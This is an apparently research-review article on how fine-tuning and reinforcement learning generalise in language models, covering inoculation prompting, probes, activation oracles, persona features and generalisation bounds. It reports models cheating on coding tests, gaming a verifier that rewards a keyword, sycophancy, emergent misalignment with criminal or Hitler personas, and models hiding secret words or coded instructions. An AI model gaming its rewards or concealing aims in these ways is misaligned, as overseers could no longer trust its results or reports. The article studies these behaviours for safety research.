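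This happens because the instruction in the prompt leaves less for training to change. If the model gives the target answer with probability p, ordinary training raises that answer's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. Adding the instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.10, so training does much less to make the model answer in Spanish generally.

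To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. A similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tests and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code did not reduce misalignment in this way. The same effect explains the result of the original control, in which the users' requests acted as inoculation prompts.

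Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method against cheating on coding tests, sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The method reduced all four without much loss of the desired skill. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

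One case, a Qwen base model, doesn't fit the explanation well. None of the prompts made the model cheat before training, yet they still prevented cheating afterwards. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction early in training, and the instruction could then account for the cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the largest practical test, using the method in reinforcement learning on tasks where models could cheat. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models.

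Inoculation prompting is sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. Anthropic reports that longer training weakened the effect in some cases. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted trait, possibly because the untrained model refuses, and instead proposes training a separate set of weights to express the trait.

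More seriously, the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against the Hitler persona with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the rate in the inoculated models was nearly 100%. Even "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the Hitler persona in some models.

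Conditional misalignment was less common when a model trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. This may be why inoculation prompting worked so well at Anthropic, though nobody has yet tested conditional misalignment thoroughly in full reinforcement learning.

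Training with a fixed prompt can also make the wanted behaviour depend on that prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore uses ordinary prompts for a small, clean part of the data, so that the model learns the wanted behaviour without the fixed prompt. Zhao and colleagues instead penalise changes to how the model responds in a reference context. In reinforcement learning, this reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested and kept the accuracy gains.

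### Measuring generalisation propensities

Each of these experiments tests one narrow training signal for one or two broad effects. Some alignment researchers propose directly studying "generalisation propensities", or which behaviour a model tends to learn when several would fit the training data about equally well. Each test would train a model on a narrow signal and measure a broader trait, as the emergent misalignment experiments do. With enough such tests, researchers could compare models and see how changes such as inoculation or filtering the pretraining data affect what models learn by default.

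The main reason to study which rules models learn from narrow data is that developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, and some failures, such as a model hiding its aims, are hard to detect from behaviour. A tendency to learn the intended rule by default would then be a useful safeguard. One objection is that research on inductive bias has mostly concerned much simpler properties than honesty or scheming, so its theories may not apply to them. Proponents of this work largely accept the objection and want to measure the complex traits directly.

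In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened one propensity at a time through prompts, examples, fine-tuning or GRPO, and measured how much the others changed. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted these side effects slightly better than the models themselves did. Predictions based on measurements from other training methods or other models were more accurate, but no single predictor worked well throughout.

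## What interpretability finds inside the trained models

Behavioural tests can't always settle whether training gave a model an ability or uncovered one, because a model may fail to show what it can do. Interpretability researchers look instead at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. To show that a model "knows" something it doesn't say, they need evidence that the information is in the activations and that the model uses it. For example, a model's activations might contain information about whether a sentence has an even number of words without this affecting what the model writes. To show that training uncovered an ability, researchers also need evidence that the model had it before training.

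### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, while the model stays fixed. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations. If it can tell nouns from verbs, the activations must contain information that distinguishes them. But the probe is trained on correct answers, so it may have learned the task from those answers.

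Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether probes trained on ELMo, an early language model, were memorising words. Their control task gives each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

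| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe's score is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe did nearly as well on tags that mean nothing.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag. A good control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. Activations from early positions worked more often,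 so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes beat these in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is available. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the model's output changes.

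### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without correct answers altogether. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations for both versions. They then subtracted each group's average, to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A linear probe gave the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimised

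L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that makes the first term zero by always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, putting wrongly answered questions in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe still scored 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations apparently contained more accurate answers than its output did. The prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so the test couldn't reveal the same gap in them.

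Many properties besides truth satisfy this loss. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Both terms of the loss are then zero, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss equally well, and finds that in practice the method picks up whichever feature is prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The 2026 stress test by Canavan and colleagues, in which political leaning displaced factual accuracy, found the same weakness in newer methods.

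### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to be explained, the method replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

which rescales v to the length of h before adding it.

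In one test, *Activation Oracles* used 20 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When a Llama model followed coded instructions that it had learned to hide, the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles were trained only on activations from the models before they learned the secrets, so the oracles can't have learned the secrets during training.

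An oracle can still infer things the model hasn't. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several facts about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself, much as a probe can learn a task itself. It might also reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the input text already revealed. The secret-word test is less open to this objection because the word wasn't in the text.

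Oracles also produce made-up answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that better training data made these less frequent, but they are still common. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met this threshold.

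Activation oracles can also give vague answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but that the oracle fails to name, so an omission isn't evidence that a concept is absent. For now, oracles seem most useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways.

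### Memorised answers in Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from spurious rewards are a natural case for these tools, because the model could already recite many of the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports a search for the layers where the trained model retrieves memorised answers. The researchers compared questions that the model got right only after training with questions that it got right both before and after. They call the first group "leaked", which assumes that the model answered those questions from memory. The model could also have started getting them right because it had learned to finish its answers or to cope with the prompt.

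They first measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Over 150 steps of training on incorrect labels, the Qwen model's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2, both rose. Qwen's perplexity stayed high on the answers to LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the model. These correlations are consistent with the model retrieving answers from memory, but a model that had become better at solving the MATH-500 problems would also assign the right answers a higher probability.

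Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output by copying it from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. Here, the researchers copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one. Accuracy recovered well with activations from layers up to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Patching the MLPs, the parts of a layer that many researchers think store facts, worked better than patching attention, which moves information between tokens. Earlier layers also did well, so patching alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. The researchers chose those layers partly because of other measurements, such as a linear probe that separated the two groups of questions best at layer 20.

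They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which token that layer favours. On one question whose answer was 4, an early signal appeared at layer 19 and the "4" appeared at layer 23. In another attempt, the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model answered 3, although layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4". The pattern is suggestive, but they show it for only a few questions.

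The researchers got stronger evidence by putting the original MLP weights back into some layers of the trained model and testing it on the leaked questions from MinervaMath, another maths test.

| Model | Accuracy on leaked questions |
|---|---|
| Trained | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 78% |
| Untrained | 50% |
| Only layers 18–20 keep their training | 42% |
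| Only layers 21–22 keep their training | 32% |
| Only layers 18–22 keep their training | 46% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 hurt performance the most, so the changes there contribute to the gain. But they don't produce it alone, since a model with trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 did worse than the untrained one. The untrained model's 50% is odd for questions it supposedly got wrong, and on MATH-500 the figure was 78%, so whether a question counts as leaked must depend heavily on how the test was run.

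In the last experiment, the researchers scaled the activity of ten neurons in a layer up or down. At layer 18, scaling them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and scaling them up raised it by 4.4. The effect is causal but small compared with the total gain of 20 points or more. The researchers chose the neurons partly because they promoted the tokens of the correct answer, so amplifying them could raise accuracy whether the model has memorised the answer or computes it.

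Llama showed none of the patterns in the middle layers, so spurious rewards don't create them in every model. But Llama hardly improved, so there was little gain to trace, and it differs from Qwen in many ways besides contamination. LiveMathBench is a better control because it tests the same Qwen model on new questions. Scaling the neurons had no consistent effect there, and resetting layers left accuracy on the newly solved questions at 70%. But the resets did affect accuracy on questions that Qwen had solved all along, which the researchers attribute to differences between the two groups of questions. Another possibility is that these layers also do some ordinary mathematics.

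Qwen's score on LiveMathBench rose slightly, and it improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. The researchers attribute this to better formatting and latent ability rather than memory. Their mechanism therefore applies to gains on memorised questions and can't explain the gains Mao and colleagues found on newly generated problems. It also applies to only one family of models. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model showed a similar pattern, but Qwen3-8B showed only some of the signs and not the patching result.

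### Features for bad characters

Emergent misalignment has provided better evidence, because researchers have found directions in the activations that can both produce it and suppress it. Many of them used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation a as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

a ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts where it is strongest.

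For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 features that had strengthened most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and used each as a steering vector. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The one with the largest effect, which they named the toxic persona, activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

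Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. One of these increased the model's factual errors, while the toxic persona feature made it suggest more crimes but did not increase factual errors. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a mixture of characters, and the mixture depends on the data.

The toxic persona's average strength also separated every aligned model in the study from every misaligned one. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misalignment showed up in tests. Both findings are correlational, but the feature could be a useful early warning of misalignment.

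Brief training on good examples reversed most of the misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if fine-tuning changed which character the model adopts than if it changed what the model knows. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so it kept some of that narrow tendency. Differences in answer length may also have contributed, as they did for Rao and colleagues.

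Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice converge on nearly the same direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured how closely activation changes agreed across three such models. The score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the OpenAI analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random features had almost no effect. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers selected by meaning worked. How much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature didn't predict the effect of steering with it, so a feature that grows stronger during training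 may not be a cause of misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of these features in a million web documents. The documents that activated the features most were often about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on them didn't reliably make the models misaligned. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did, with up to 10.8% of the models' answers being misaligned. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. They couldn't test whether the models had originally learned the features from documents like these.

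### Finding the direction before the training

Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but fine-tuning might produce the same behaviour in another way. To test this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Across four subjects, these differences lay largely in one small shared subspace, meaning a set of a few directions and their combinations. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, subtracting UUᵀh from an activation h removes the part of h that lies in the subspace.

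| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Same, with the subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| No harmful fine-tuning, subspace added to the activations | Up to 45.4% |

This is the most direct evidence that harmful fine-tuning works through something the model already has. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so by then the model may have had other ways to produce it.

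The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, since the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was training on. The random subspace used as a control had the same number of dimensions, but Nadaf didn't check that it carried as much of the model's activity. A fairer control would remove a subspace that is equally active but unrelated to character.

Nadaf's subspace came from a model already trained as an assistant, so that training might have created it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy formed in OLMo-3-7B within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. Nadaf's subspace may plausibly have formed during pretraining too, although the model and method were different.

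### What would count against "already there"

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that research on misalignment often relies on too few causal interventions. By that standard, the claim that training switches on something already in the model is well supported for emergent misalignment in one model, Nadaf's. The steering results in GPT-4o and the open models support the weaker claim that existing features are enough to produce the behaviour. The resets show that certain layers contribute to the gain in Qwen's maths scores. But the researchers ran most of these tests on the trained model, so they haven't shown that the retrieval mechanism existed before training.

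The usual method is also biased towards finding that fine-tuning reuses existing features. It compares the models using a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary pretraining text, which finds features that exist before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning created a new feature, this comparison could miss it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest crosscoders, which learn features from the original and fine-tuned models together.

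Another difficulty is that emergent misalignment is uncommon in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12, and it appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. If most models have features for bad characters, having such a feature can't be enough to cause emergent misalignment, and the theory needs to explain when fine-tuning will strengthen it.

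Nadaf's measurements of the first training step don't settle this. That step pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly with insecure code than with the same code requested for teaching. But ordinary chat data pushed it that way even more strongly, so most of the push from insecure code had nothing to do with bad intent.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving the answers the original model gives to a questionnaire when playing each of many characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, a change of character would be enough to explain the misalignment. If preserving the characters prevented the misalignment, that would support the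 explanation based on damage.

Stopping the misalignment by removing a direction that was absent before fine-tuning would be stronger evidence against the claim. So would finding that removing an equally active but unrelated subspace works as well as removing Nadaf's.

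## What theories of deep learning generalisation explain

Interpretability can show how a trained model produces a behaviour, but not why training reached that solution when others fit the data equally well. Theories of generalisation try to explain why, but researchers developed most of them for smaller networks trained from scratch on labelled data.

### Networks that can memorise anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned all of these labels, but it classified only 9.8% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again reached 100% on the training images and classified 85.8% of new images correctly. On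 ImageNet, a much larger set, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

Classical theory explains good performance on new data by a limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, uses coin tosses. Give each of n training inputs a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model h in the class H that agrees best with these labels, and average over many rounds of tosses:

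R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A class that can match every sequence of tosses has R = 1, and a very inflexible class has R near 0. For problems with two classes, the following holds for every model in H with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With R = 0.05, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error is at most about seven percentage points above the training error. For a network that can learn any labels, R is about 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. This is correct but gives no reason to expect a test accuracy of 85.8% rather than 9.8%.

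The random-label experiment showed that gradient descent can reach models that fit pure noise, so generalisation can't be explained by gradient descent reaching only a small, simple part of what the network could represent. Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, doesn't explain it either. The network reached 85.8% test accuracy without weight decay or altered copies of the images, and adding both raised it only to 89.1%.

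Unlike coin-flip rewards, these labels stay the same each time an image comes up, so the network can memorise them.

### Scattered and concentrated mistakes

A network can also learn the right rule from mostly wrong labels. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and only 20% of its labels are correct. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each wrong class gets about 8.9% of the labels (80% / 9), so the correct class is still the most common. A model that learned these frequencies and always chose the most likely class would be right every time.

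Suppose instead that 20% of the pictures of the digit 4 have the correct label, 30% are labelled 9, and the other eight digits share the remaining 50%. The labels are as accurate as before, but the same model would classify every 4 as a 9.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one, so the right label appeared 10.9% of the time and each wrong one 9.9%. Their best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, concentrating the mistakes on particular wrong digits made little difference to accuracy until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

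The network needed more clean labels as the proportion of noisy ones rose. With ten noisy labels for each clean one, it needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. The updates from random labels mostly cancel out, leaving a small, consistent update from the correct ones. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a version of this result for evenly spread mistakes, and leaves mistakes that depend on the class or the input to future work.

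This theory explains part of weak-to-strong generalisation, including the large gains that Burns and colleagues found with randomly flipped labels. Real teachers' mistakes follow patterns, so the theories of misfit and expansion need further assumptions.

The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a faulty verifier. Random mistakes by the verifier slowed learning but hardly changed the final score. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, kept most of its correct reasoning and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and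 Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final scores as 64.3% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python" and 85.6% for a correct verifier.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that wrongly accepts one rare word makes very few mistakes at first, so its J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, starts close to 1. Rad and colleagues predict steady learning when J is positive, but they treat J as fixed. Here the model could lower J by using the word more often. The habit of writing code had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it ruined these models' performance because their code gave wrong sums.

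Random mistakes aren't always harmless either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the verifier reversed its verdicts on a fixed share of the questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the average J was still positive, at 0.4. The theory's prediction about the direction of learning was therefore wrong for Llama.

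### Which solution gradient descent prefers

If many solutions fit the training data, how the model generalises depends on which one the optimiser reaches. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the data require only that 2a + b = 5. Every gradient points along (2, 1) or in the opposite direction, so gradient descent starting from (0, 0) stops at (2, 1), which is the smallest solution. Starting from (0, 2), it stops at (1.2, 2.6). In both cases it finds the solution closest to where it started.

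Researchers call this an implicit bias because nothing in the training objective favours a nearby solution. It is a theorem for linear models trained with small enough steps, but the theorem doesn't cover deep networks. For a pretrained model, it suggests that fine-tuning will tend to find a solution that requires little change. The earlier calculation of how insecure code could lead to broadly bad behaviour relies on this reasoning. Which solution is "closest" depends on the optimiser and on how the network's parameters represent its behaviour.

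Implicit bias can also make overfitting harmless. Suppose 100 film reviews are all positive, but 10 have the wrong label, so 90 labels are +1 and 10 are −1. The model's score for review i is b + cᵢ, where b reflects what all positive reviews have in common and cᵢ depends on details found only in that review. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest parameters that fit every label:

b = (sum of the labels) / (n + 1) = 80 / 101 = 0.79

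The private part cᵢ is then 0.21 for a correctly labelled review and −1.79 for a mislabelled one. The model reproduces all 100 labels, including the mistakes. A new positive review has none of the old reviews' private details, so its score is 0.79 and the model correctly classifies it as positive.

This is called benign overfitting, or benign interpolation. It happens only when the model ties the mistakes to features that new inputs rarely share. If all ten mislabelled reviews mentioned the same actor, the model could tie the wrong label to that actor and repeat the mistake whenever a new review mentioned them. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, adopts the working hypothesis that training favours some of the models that fit the data over others.

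*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) extends this idea to networks whose internal features change during training. It divides the possible errors on the training set into a "signal channel", where training reduces them, and a "reservoir", where the remaining errors can't affect predictions on new inputs. Within the signal channel, a pattern shared by many examples moves the predictions in proportion to the training time T, while random fluctuations between batches move them only in proportion to √T. By the same reasoning, coin-flip rewards would make the model's predictions drift without steadily improving. But the theory assumes a fixed training set, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data.

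### Whether simplicity explains anything

According to many of these accounts, training tends to find simple solutions, and simple solutions generalise. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to the second claim. Classical theory proves that a small class of models generalises, whether or not its members are simple. They know of no theorem showing that a single model generalises because it is simple, and they argue that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the model. The class of curves sin(αx), for example, has only one parameter but infinite capacity.

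They also show why bounds on the gap between training and true error can't explain benign interpolation. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, no model can have an error below 10% on new labels that are equally noisy. A model that fits its training data perfectly therefore has a gap of at least ten percentage points, however much data it trains on.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes nearly the opposite position. Wilson argues that ordinary models behave in the same way and that decades-old theory covers them. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

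loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ² (with γ > 1)

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but it uses high powers only when the data require them, so it also describes simple data well. Wilson calls this preference for low powers a soft inductive bias because it makes some solutions less likely without excluding any.

The theorem that Wilson relies on assigns each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

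true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The theorem does link a single model to generalisation, but through the model's weight rather than its simplicity. It would still hold if someone gave high weights to very complicated models. Describing models in a fixed code gives high weights to those with short descriptions, and these models form a small class because there can be only a few short descriptions. Both sides can therefore accept the theorem. They still disagree about why the solutions that work for real data should have short descriptions, which is a question about the world rather than the theorem.

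### Fine-tuning as a small step

If fine-tuning hardly moves the parameters, a straight-line approximation may be enough. Let θ₀ be the pretrained parameters and Δ the change. Then a model's output f for input x is about

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ

When the model takes a gradient step on another input x′, its output for x changes by about

−η · e · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

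Here η is the learning rate and e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for x′. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input affects the output for another. It depends only on the pretrained model and the two inputs, so in principle researchers could compute it before fine-tuning. The theorem about teachers and students with a shared starting point uses the same approximation.

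In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks. It often described fine-tuning well when the task came with a meaningful prompt, such as "It was" followed by a blank to fill with "great" or "terrible", but did poorly without one. The prompt makes the task close to pretraining, so the model starts nearly right and needs little change. This could also explain why a model with 100 million parameters doesn't overfit a few dozen examples.

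Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, keep the model close to its starting point with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². They prove that after training time t the parameters have moved at most a constant times

(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

This factor equals t without the penalty, but with λ = 0.5 it never exceeds 2, however long training lasts. Their bound on the difference between the real model's outputs and the approximation still grows with t, so it is not very informative for long runs. Too strong a penalty also prevents the model from learning the task.

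Fine-tuning may also need very few directions. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of adjustable values that training needs to get close to full performance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning while adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which fixed random matrices spread across the network. The model reached about 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

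How much it improved is less clear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Across six maths tests, adjusting 196 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, which is 87% of the gain from training the whole model (to 55.2%). Those numbers take up only a few hundred bytes, too little to hold a method for solving competition problems, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the frozen parameters.

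Imitating written solutions worked much less well at this size. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 adjustable numbers and 84% with 120, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces the model to store irrelevant details of each solution, whereas a reward carries at most one bit per rollout, all of it about success. The Qwen models needed fewer adjustable numbers than the Llama models, which the researchers say may be because Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining.

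A small linear step poorly describes the random-reward runs that collapsed or had exploding gradients. The kernel at the starting point can't have stayed reliable during those runs.

### Bounds for real language models

Wilson's theorem becomes practical when ln(1/P(h)) is replaced by an upper limit based on the size C(h) of the compressed model in bits:

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h)

For fine-tuning, only the change to the model counts towards the bound, since the pretrained model was fixed beforehand. Suppose the change takes 6,000 bits and the training set has 456,285 questions. With δ = 0.05, accuracy on new questions is at most 6.8 points below training accuracy. If the change takes 14,796 times as many bits, the bound allows a gap of over 800 points, which is useless because accuracy can't fall by more than 100.

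*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports roughly these proportions. It uses a PAC-Bayes bound, one of a family of results closely related to Wilson's theorem. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, then trained a student to match it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five possible values. On average, the students' changes compressed to about 1/14,796 of the size of the teachers' changes.

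The students kept 84 to 97% of the teachers' performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51% above the base model's. These students therefore cannot have only memorised their training questions.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the students had gained new capabilities, but the bound doesn't show that. It covers whatever the reward measures, and some of their rewards required a particular answer format, so a model that had learned only the format would get the same guarantee. The bound applies only to new questions from the same source, so it doesn't cover a preference for owls or a habit of giving bad advice about other subjects.

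For pretraining, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave useful bounds by treating each document as one example, but only for heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated each token as an example instead. At two bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 billion bits, which is small compared with 1.2 trillion training tokens. The bounds cover models up to LLaMA2-70B, but they apply only to new continuations of passages from the training data.

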